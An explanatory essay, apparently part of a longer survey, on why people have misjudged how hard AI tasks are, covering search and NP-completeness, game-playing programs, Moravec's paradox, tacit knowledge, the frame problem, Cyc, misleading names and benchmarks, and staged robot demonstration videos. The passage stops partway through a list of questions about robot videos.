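While Lighthill was writing, computer scientists were analyzing the combinatorial explosion more rigorously. In 1971 Stephen Cook studied a class of problems, called NP, whose proposed solutions are quick to check, even if finding a solution is hard. "Quick" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, rather than exponentially. Cook proved that a quick procedure can translate every NP problem into the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that every NP problem can also be quickly translated into each of 21 problems, many of them practical, such as packing items of different sizes into a limited space.

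Problems of this kind are called NP-complete. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. A researcher whose program became hopelessly slow could no longer assume that a better program would be fast enough, because the difficulty might lie in the problem itself.

This explanation has limits, because the theory concerns methods that always give an exact answer, even in the worst case. Many real cases are easier, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Engineers checking the designs of computer chips now routinely use programs that solve logical formulas with millions of variables.

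The theory also applies to people. McCarthy argued that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer. The explosion alone therefore cannot explain why people could do things that programs could not. People must have had some way of avoiding most of the search. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human chess player considers far fewer than 100 positions before making a move. Dreyfus thought that players see which part of the board matters, without consciously comparing alternatives, before they start to calculate.

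### How programs mastered chess and Go

A chess program can shrink the tree by ignoring some moves, which reduces b, or by stopping early and estimating who is ahead, which reduces d. One way of ignoring moves, called alpha-beta pruning, carries no risk of error. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the remaining replies to that move. If it happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to check only about twice the square root of the full number of sequences. For a game with 10 choices and 20 steps, this cuts the time from over 3,000 years to about 20 seconds.

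Progress in computer chess was slow at first. Dreyfus reported that the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. He wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, but lost to one two years later. McCarthy bet £250 that computers would make much faster progress by 1978, and lost.

McCarthy expected that playing at master level would require programs to recognise the patterns that players call chess ideas. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, relied much more on speed. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them on thousands of features, which its designers had mostly chosen and adjusted by hand. Deep Blue therefore still fitted Lighthill's description of chess programs as combining human judgement with the computer's speed.

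Go was harder because a player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging a position. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks instead. One network suggested moves to consider, and another estimated who would win. DeepMind trained the first network on human games, but a later program, AlphaZero, learned entirely by playing against itself. At chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined about 60 million.

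AlphaZero learned its own heuristics, a task for which Sutherland had seen no solution in 1972. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel had already written a checkers program that improved its evaluation of positions through play. Extending this idea to Go took much larger networks and far more computing power.

### Why this did not carry over to physical tasks

Board games are unusually convenient for this kind of learning. The rules are exact, both players can see everything, and it is clear who has won. AlphaZero could play 44 million practice games of chess in nine hours because it did not have to move physical pieces. A robot that attempted a task once a minute would take more than 80 years to make that many attempts.

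A robot also has far more choices. An arm with seven joints, each of which can move at any of 10 speeds, has 10 million possible commands at any moment. If the robot chooses a command 20 times a second, there are 10¹⁴⁰ possible sequences for one second of movement. Many of these are nearly identical, so a sensible program would not compare them all. But it would still have to predict roughly what each kind of movement would do, and predicting how a wet plate will slide is much harder than predicting where a bishop will end up on a chessboard.

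McCarthy drew a similar contrast in his reply to Lighthill, who had praised automatic landing systems as a success for conventional engineering. Those systems guided an aircraft by radio to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. McCarthy wrote that landing on an unprepared dirt strip would be harder because the system would have to find the strip by sight, distinguish it from a road, and detect cows, potholes and mud. Most household chores also involve unpredictable surroundings, unlike chess and Go.

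### The first-step fallacy

Success on small problems encouraged researchers to expect that they would soon solve the harder ones. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel described this mistake in machine translation. Researchers had solved many problems in their first year and came to feel that a working system was close. But they had solved the easiest problems first, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed".

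Dreyfus applied the same criticism to the whole of AI. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, made the same joke about a monkey. Mitchell credits Bar-Hillel with naming this the "first-step fallacy" and gives later examples, including descriptions of Deep Blue and IBM's question-answering system Watson as first steps towards something much larger.

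If a program has 10 choices to search at each step, a problem of 20 steps takes a thousand trillion times as much work as a problem of 5 steps. It is easy to underestimate this difference, because a program that instantly solves 5-step problems may seem to be a quarter of the way to solving 20-step ones.

Feigenbaum and Feldman argued that nobody had shown machines faced an insurmountable obstacle to reaching human intelligence. Dreyfus answered that an alchemist could have said the same about turning lead into gold. Both had a point. Early success is poor evidence that a method will reach its goal, but this does not show that the goal is out of reach. Dreyfus also claimed that digital computers were already close to their limits, and his more specific claims have held up poorly. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for suggesting that a computer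 could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In the 1980s Russell Andersson built a robot at Bell Labs that could play the game.

### Were language models a first step?

Large language models are the strongest counterexample to the fallacy. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Although this task looks narrow, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could also translate, answer questions, do simple arithmetic and write short programs without separate training for any of these. Mitchell's examples of the fallacy included a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", but GPT-3's successors can do so much more that the description now looks reasonable.

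*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, an online response to Mitchell's paper, made this objection in 2021. It accepted that the fallacy was real but argued that GPT-3 was already somewhat general. It guessed, without any measurement, that GPT-3 had 1 per cent of general intelligence and a chess program 0.001 per cent. Its other example is stronger. Methods developed for board games carried over quickly to other problems that involve searching a tree, so even narrow success can spread, though mostly to problems with a similar structure.

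Predicting text is a narrow task, but the text itself covers a very broad range of subjects. The training data include proofs, recipes, arguments, computer programs and the same stories in several languages. Being able to follow a proof helps in predicting its next line. A chess program learns nothing comparable, because its training data contain only chess. By 2020 researchers had also found that prediction errors fell steadily and predictably as they used larger networks, more text and more computing power. This trend was better evidence of progress than a few impressive demonstrations, and researchers had nothing like it for GPS. It showed that the method was still improving, though not which abilities would appear.

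Language models are a limited counterexample, because the narrow task of predicting text does not account for everything they can do. Developers now follow it with other training, such as rewarding correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. Predicting text has also not been enough to give a robot skilful hands.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, considered the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child who looks for his toy box and finds it. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a program would need an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge to translate such sentences reliably, and he thought it hopeless to supply that knowledge. Language models now choose the right meaning, so he was wrong to think that no computer would ever have the knowledge, though he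 was right that the electronic dictionaries of his day were not the first step towards this.

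## Abilities people use without noticing

Most readers of Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen immediately think of a playpen, without noticing that they have ruled out a writing pen. People also see, walk and follow conversations without knowing how they do it. AI researchers cannot write rules for an ability that nobody can describe, and they are likely to underestimate how complicated it is.

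### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that the results were a shock. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

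Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, while perception and movement are hard for machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old.

Minsky reached a similar view by trying to build a robot. In the late 1960s, he and Papert wanted a mechanical hand and a television camera to build towers from children's blocks. Minsky described the work in *Easy Things Are Hard*, part of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). One program had to find the edges of the blocks and recognise the hand. When it made mistakes, the team added programs that used touch sensors in the fingers to check where things were. Other programs steered the hand around obstacles, planned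 the tower, and checked after every step that the plan had worked. The robot also needed a way to avoid reusing blocks already in the tower, which people regard as common sense. The project took several years and hundreds of small programs. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

Herbert Simon took the opposite view. In a remark that Mitchell quotes, he said, "Everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", which he gave as the time it takes to recognise your mother. If he was right, a program could start from a description of a scene and ignore how the brain produces one. Most symbolic AI did start there. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who published Simon's remark in 1985, thought the interesting part was how the brain gets from millions of dots of light to the word "mother" in a tenth of a second. A neuron needs a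 few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so the brain has time for only a few dozen steps in a row. It must therefore do an enormous amount of work in parallel, and people are conscious only of the result.

### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Combined with Minsky's point about awareness, the argument has four steps:

1. The survival of humans and their ancestors has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made large parts of the brain very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old.
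2. The older abilities work automatically and nearly everyone has them, so people take them for granted. Reasoning takes conscious effort, and some people are much better at it than others.
3. People judge the difficulty of a task by how much effort it takes and how few people can do it.
4. They therefore underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that sees and moves, and overestimate how hard it is to build one that reasons.

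People are bad at some kinds of reasoning. Moravec's example was William Shanks, who spent several years calculating pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873. He had made a mistake, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

The argument is that people misjudge difficulty and that older abilities are harder to build. There is good evidence for the first claim. Papert, who, like Minsky, was among the best-informed people in the field, gave his students one summer to solve a large part of computer vision.

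The engineering claim, that older abilities are harder to build, is plausible but has much less support. Detecting light is one of the oldest abilities animals have, yet a light sensor costs almost nothing. Language is recent by evolutionary standards, but programs handled it badly for about sixty years. Moravec could reply that language depends on older abilities, since he believed reasoning works only because unconscious knowledge of the physical world supports it. But if any new ability can count as partly old, its age no longer predicts how hard it will be to build.

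*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) proposes a way to test the evolutionary explanation. If evolution has perfected an ability, people should differ little in how well they perform it, so researchers can measure how much people vary at different tasks and check whether AI does worse where they vary least. This is better than guessing how old each ability is, but practice could also explain why people vary little. They may all walk about equally well because they have all practised every day since infancy.

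*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) restates the explanation in terms of survival, arguing that the abilities most natural to people are those that mattered most for staying alive, which need not be the simplest. It concludes that humans are specialists who mistake their own specialities for general intelligence. Even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people. This is a useful warning against judging how hard a task is by how hard people find it, but the paper assumes that the paradox holds.

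### Did researchers choose examples that fit?

Many people now use Moravec's paradox to mean that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticized this version, arguing that nobody had ever tested it. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the results.

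Narayanan thinks the pattern appears because researchers ignore two large groups of tasks. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is, but nobody writes papers about them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. In the tasks that remain, human and machine difficulty are bound to look like opposites. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a short online essay, instead attributes the pattern to memory, because people remember the surprising cases and forget the ones that match their expectations. It concludes that human and machine difficulty are just not well aligned.

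Before *Mind Children* appeared, Allen Newell (1983) had made a related criticism in a history of the field. He called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were very difficult. He traced the idea to a split between two groups of researchers around 1960. One group described intelligence with continuous quantities, as in Rosenblatt's perceptron, and worked on recognising letters, speech and images. The other wrote symbolic programs and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. Each group had picked the tasks that suited its methods. By 1971 the main international AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

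This helps explain why symbolic AI had so little success with perception, since many of its researchers were not working on it. But it does not explain why pattern recognition specialists, who did work on perception, also took until the 2010s to build systems that could reliably recognise everyday objects.

No one has run Narayanan's full test, but researchers have measured parts of it. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language, all involving written text. The correlation between their rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of confusing sentence by difficulty and found that larger models generally came closer to the human order. Within language, what is harder for people tends to be harder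 for AI too, which contradicts the popular version of the paradox.

How hard a task is for people does not reliably predict how hard it is for AI models. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles for which all three human answers were wrong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in puzzles with restrictions on spelling, models missed words such as "data" and "papa" over 92 per cent of the time, although more than 80 per cent of people found them.

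The differences between fields can be much larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing tests to estimate that the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The designers of one computer-use test traced 75 per cent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

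This fits Moravec's original claim much better than the popular one. On most of METR's programming tests, tasks that took people longer were also harder for AI, but a model that could do an hour's worth of programming could fail at a few minutes of aiming a mouse. To explain how both can be true, a commenter on the online essay suggested that human abilities may cover only a narrow band of the possible difficulty in each field, and that the band may lie very high for vision and very low for arithmetic. Harder images would then be harder for both people and machines, even though a machine that could multiply any two numbers could not handle the easiest image.

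METR's data are still not a fair sample. All the tasks except self-driving are done on a computer, and METR notes that the tests barely cover the main skills of managers and nurses.

### Vision and speech since 2012

Machines improved quickly at perception in the 2010s, which is difficult to explain if perception is hard for them by nature. In 2012 a deep neural network entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories and may make five guesses per photograph. It was wrong about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors than a person who had trained for the test. In 2016 a Microsoft system matched professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls.

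Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but lacked fast enough chips. Moravec could largely accept this, because he thought perception needed far more computing power than reasoning. But it means his phrase "difficult or impossible" described a limit of the computers of 1988 rather than a permanent one.

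In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. This rule of thumb is almost the opposite of the paradox. Mitchell compares it to Simon's remark and thinks it vastly underestimates unconscious thought. The rule was a fair description of labelling pictures and transcribing speech, but it works less well for what people do with what they perceive, such as catching a cup that slips off a table or playing charades, an example Mitchell takes from the psychologist Gary Marcus.

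The part of the paradox about movement has held up much better. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) acknowledged considerable progress in perception and mobility but called the asymmetry "surprisingly resilient". By 2026, AI could write software and prove theorems, but household robots still needed human operators for complex chores. Even Moravec had underestimated the difficulty of movement. In 1991 he predicted that between about 2000 and 2010 general-purpose robots would clean bathrooms, tune up cars and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He expected robots that could reason like people to come last, in the 2030s.

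Narayanan has also been too pessimistic about reasoning. He called superhuman AI reasoning a myth and gave scientific research as an example of an unsolved problem. AI has since helped solve well-known open problems in mathematics. But he also suggested that reasoning improves fastest where a program can get quick and accurate feedback. This is possible in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof, whereas no program can reliably tell which of a million legal arguments is best.

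### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill or knowledge that a person has but cannot put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers towards that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright again. If the bicycle leans at an angle θ and travels at speed v, the radius r of the curve that balances it is given by

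1/r = g tan θ / v²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the cyclist needs to turn only a quarter as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

The economist David Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the effect on employment, which is that companies struggle to automate work when the people who do it cannot explain how they do it. For example, nobody can tell a programmer the rules for recognising a face or calming an angry customer.

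Hubert Dreyfus argued that the same is true of many expert skills. In 1980 he and his brother Stuart described how people learn to drive. A beginner follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience, drivers also consider the sound of the engine, and an expert changes gear without thinking about it. The Dreyfus brothers believed that experts no longer follow the rules, even unconsciously. Experts who are asked for their rules tend to recite the ones they learned as beginners, and a program built from these will perform like a beginner.

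To test this, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play games at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at a rate of about one a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. If he had been consciously working through rules, the adding should have ruined his play. The test involved only one player, and it does not exclude the possibility that the brain applies rules unconsciously.

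Such tacit skills were an obstacle to symbolic AI in particular. Dreyfus took them as evidence that digital computers could not match human experts, but a computer need not get its skills from written rules. AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions from examples and practice, and its designers could not write down how it did so, just as Go masters cannot write down how they judge them.

### The frame and qualification problems

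McCarthy accepted that people rarely put common sense into words, but he thought researchers could work it out and write it down in formal logic. Two difficulties soon appeared, even in very simple situations.

The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is how to state briefly what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a program is told that a red block is on a table and that a robot then paints it blue. The program can deduce the new colour, but it cannot deduce that the block is still on the table unless someone adds that painting a block does not move it. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts that might change, a programmer could need nearly 100,000 such statements.

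An obvious remedy is to assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. The planning program for the robot Shakey worked this way. But many effects are indirect. Moving a tray also moves the cups on it, and it is impractical to list everything that could stand on a tray.

People can pick out the relevant consequences of an action without considering the irrelevant ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with an imaginary robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it pulls the wagon out of the room without working out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a version that considers all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this new robot is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls.

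McCarthy's qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. He returned to the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who cross a river by boat. The boat must not leak, and if it is a rowboat, it needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However many conditions a programmer lists, somebody can think of another, such as that nobody has chained the boat to a tree. A program that had to prove every condition before acting would never use the boat, because the puzzle mentions none of them.

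People assume that the boat works unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot express this, because in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows. McCarthy's solution, published in 1980, was a method called circumscription. In a simplified form, the programmer writes one rule:

*If x is a boat and x is not abnormal, then people can cross the river in x.*

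The program then assumes that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. Given only that there is a boat, it infers that the missionaries can cross. If the fact that the boat leaks is later added, and another rule classes leaky boats as abnormal, the program withdraws that conclusion.

Assumptions of this kind can conflict. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. The program should conclude that the victim dies, but it can also infer that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the victim survived. Both stories contain the same number of unexpected changes, so the program has no basis for choosing the sensible one. Logicians later found ways to handle this example and much of the original frame problem, but someone still had to give the program the facts about leaks, oars, chains and everything else that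 matters in daily life.

### Expert systems and Cyc

Expert systems avoided most of these difficulties by staying within one subject. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 trial, specialists judged treatments for ten patients without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, a higher share than for any of the five Stanford medical faculty members in the trial.

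McCarthy showed in 1984 how little knowledge the medical program MYCIN contained beyond its rules. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration first. A doctor would know to replace the lost fluids, and MYCIN's designers had relied on such knowledge without including it in the program. Moravec remarked that a medical program might even prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

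In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down the missing knowledge by hand. Lenat (1995) gave examples of what his team entered, including that nobody can eat while asleep and that a person's nose is usually visible but the heart is not. Another example was that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat expected that Cyc could learn the rest by reading once it had enough of this knowledge.

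In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc*, puts the actual totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The extra rules did not bring the breakthrough Lenat had predicted, and Liu concludes that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

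Other assessments are more favourable but mostly agree about the outcome. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), from the US defence research agency DARPA, called Cyc impressive but found that it had not become a generally useful source of common sense. Questions in ordinary English never quite matched its precise symbols, and people had to adapt its concepts for each new application. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argued that such projects had concentrated on what a program should know and neglected how it would use this knowledge to pursue goals in the world. Cyc did have more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules by 2019. Companies and government programmes also funded versions for particular subjects, according to *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021).

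Outsiders have struggled to check any of this. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complaining that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. A smaller free version last appeared in 2012, and *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021) left Cyc out of its comparison because no research licence was available. Cyc clearly did not do what Lenat promised, but it is still unknown how much common sense it has.

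### Common sense learned from text

Lenat thought that people would have to enter common sense by hand because nobody publishes it. Even children's encyclopedias do not mention that you must be awake to eat. He was right that books seldom state such facts, but books contain plenty of indirect evidence for them. People in stories wake up and then have breakfast, and hardly anyone eats while asleep. A language model that learns to predict text can learn from such patterns that people are awake when they eat, even if no text says so.

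In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The program has to work out what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". By 2019 language models answered about 90 per cent of the original questions correctly, but ChatGPT later still made mistakes that no person would. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) reported that it had told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc, whose reasoning people can inspect step by step.

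Language models have since improved greatly without Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) notes significant progress on many of the tasks Lenat originally wanted Cyc for, including translation, correcting grammar and understanding speech. According to the paper, it is still unsettled how far a system can get without an explicit store of everyday knowledge.

The remaining weaknesses are uneven. *CogToM* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people see, know, believe and want. On most kinds of question, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed with each other. But on some kinds where the experts agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, average accuracy was between 30 and 80 per cent. It was among the lowest on questions about what people perceive. People regarded the questions as common sense,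 though the best models must have done better than these averages.

Models can also have trouble ignoring irrelevant information, as Dennett's robot did. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam in which some questions contained an irrelevant detail. The detail hurt their performance most on problems they had rated as easy. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings had little to do with which problems they could solve.

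## How names, demonstrations and funding fed optimism

People misjudge how hard a task is partly because they cannot see how their own minds do it. AI researchers have also, often unintentionally, made their machines look more capable than they were through the names they chose, the demonstrations they gave and the promises they made to funders.

### Wishful mnemonics

A computer runs a routine in the same way whether its name is UNDERSTAND or G0034, but a person may take the first name as a description of what the routine does. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called names like UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics". He warned that a researcher who used them could mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised researchers to use a name like G0034 instead and then see whether they could convince anyone that the routine did some part of understanding.

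A routine that looks up each word of a sentence in a table and returns the entries seems, if it is named UNDERSTAND, to be a crude form of understanding that needs only a bigger table. Naming it G0034 would make it clear that the routine only looks up words, and that its programmer still has to explain what this has to do with understanding.

McDermott thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused "needless excitement and distraction", according to an extract in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*. He suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead, which is clumsy but describes how the program worked.

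The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a similar complaint about the term "artificial intelligence". She argues that applying it to programs that play chess, translate and predict how proteins fold is part of a marketing pitch, because the shared name suggests a single flexible technology when the programs are separate and each built for one task. That fairly describes the leading chess programs, but a single language model can now translate, answer questions and write software.

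### Publicity for the perceptron and Watson

On 7 July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, held a press conference in Washington. Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation of the perceptron on an IBM 704 computer, according to *The machine that learned too early* (2026). The next day the New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious.

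Rosenblatt (1958) calculated how well a perceptron would tell squares from circles after seeing 100 of each in various positions. With 100 units assigned to each answer, it would correctly identify a shape from its training 92 per cent of the time and a new one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. He reported that simulations had confirmed his main predictions. This was an achievement because nobody had given the program a rule for recognising squares.

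Rosenblatt and his funders exaggerated, as journalists did. In his article, Rosenblatt introduced a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind", although he also warned readers not to expect practical applications soon. His funders announced in the Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) that he had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that could recognise its surroundings without human training, although the machine itself was still about a year from completion.

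Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, blamed the popular press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He quoted an Oklahoma headline about a "Frankenstein Monster" and insisted that the perceptron was mainly a model of the brain, not an invention for recognising patterns. Dobson's later history, *Perceptron*, spreads the blame more fairly among the funders, the press and Rosenblatt himself. In 1958 Rosenblatt had written that a perceptron could "in principle" read handwriting and respond to spoken commands, a claim that could become a forecast if a reporter simply left out "in principle".

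In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* by searching a large store of text for possible answers and scoring the evidence for each. It also answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Mitchell cites an IBM executive who later said that Watson could "read" every health-care text in existence within seconds. IBM also advertised that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages".

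The word "read" covers both finding the phrase that answers a quiz question and studying a report of a drug trial. A doctor who reads the report can judge whether its results apply to a particular patient, which answering a quiz question does not require. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson and shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

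### Benchmarks named after abilities

Researchers often name benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, after the ability they hope to measure. Mitchell considers this another kind of wishful mnemonic. On the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, for example, programs scored higher than people, and headlines announced that computers were becoming better than humans at reading. But the programs only had to pick out the answer from a short passage. If a question began with "When", a program could often do well by choosing a nearby date.

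In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. They ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks. If the names are accurate, rankings should agree more closely between tests of the same ability than between tests of different abilities. But rankings on tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as those on tests of the same ability, and rankings on safety tests that shared a label often agreed only weakly.

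BBQ, a widely used test, is supposed to measure social bias. Its accuracy score ranked models in an order closer to that of the reasoning tests than to that of the other bias tests, so a developer might raise the score by making a model better at reasoning without making it less biased. The evidence about knowledge and reasoning is less conclusive. The same models may be the best at both, as the best pupils may come top in both history and physics even though the subjects are different.

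### Do humanlike words mislead people?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. They asked American participants for their views on AI before and after reading several articles, and analysed 815 responses. Some participants read that nobody knows how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on their views about losing control of AI, AI replacing human workers, or AI's overall effect on society. Articles warning of disaster did change people's views, so the experiment could detect a change.

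This is good evidence that a single article's vocabulary has little effect on the public, but it does not test McDermott's main worry, which was about researchers who use a word every day for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate AI and pursue questionable research. But such models have since helped to prove famous conjectures, so people who took the word seriously did not always expect too much.

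A robot's body can have the same effect as a name. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dancing robot arm may just seem "cool", but a humanoid doing the same dance leads people to assume it can do more. Viewers know that a person who can dance can also carry a tray, and they may expect the same of the robot.

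### What a robot video can hide

Newman calls demonstration videos a poor way to judge progress, because viewers may be watching the only success in 100 attempts. If a robot succeeds with probability p and its makers film n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that succeeds once in ten tries has a 52 per cent chance of producing a video of a success within seven takes, and a 90 per cent chance within 22. A robot that succeeds once in 100 tries needs 69 takes for an even chance, which is less than six hours of filming at five minutes a take.

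Editing can hide even more failures. Suppose a chore has five steps and the robot succeeds at each step half the time. It will complete the whole chore about once in 32 attempts. But if the makers film each step separately, they will need an average of only ten takes to assemble a video of the whole chore. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, noticed in a video of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, that every shot except a slow walk on flat ground lasted two or three seconds. He said in NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot* that scientific papers require uncut footage.

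An uncut video of repeated successes is much better evidence of a robot's reliability than a video of one success. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row, while one that succeeds once in ten tries has a one in ten billion chance.

Remote control can make a robot look much more intelligent than it is. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, and news organisations later reported that people had remotely controlled much of this. Makers often don't say whether a robot in a video is being controlled by a person. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting by itself, and five gave no indication either way. The selection was small, and a maker's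 statement doesn't prove that the robot was acting by itself.

A viewer can ask several questions about a robot video:

- Is it real? In August 2026 people shared a video of a race at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Detection tools did not flag it, but its creator confirmed that it was AI-generated, as Anika K (2026), in *AI-Generated Video Shared To Show a Race*, reported.
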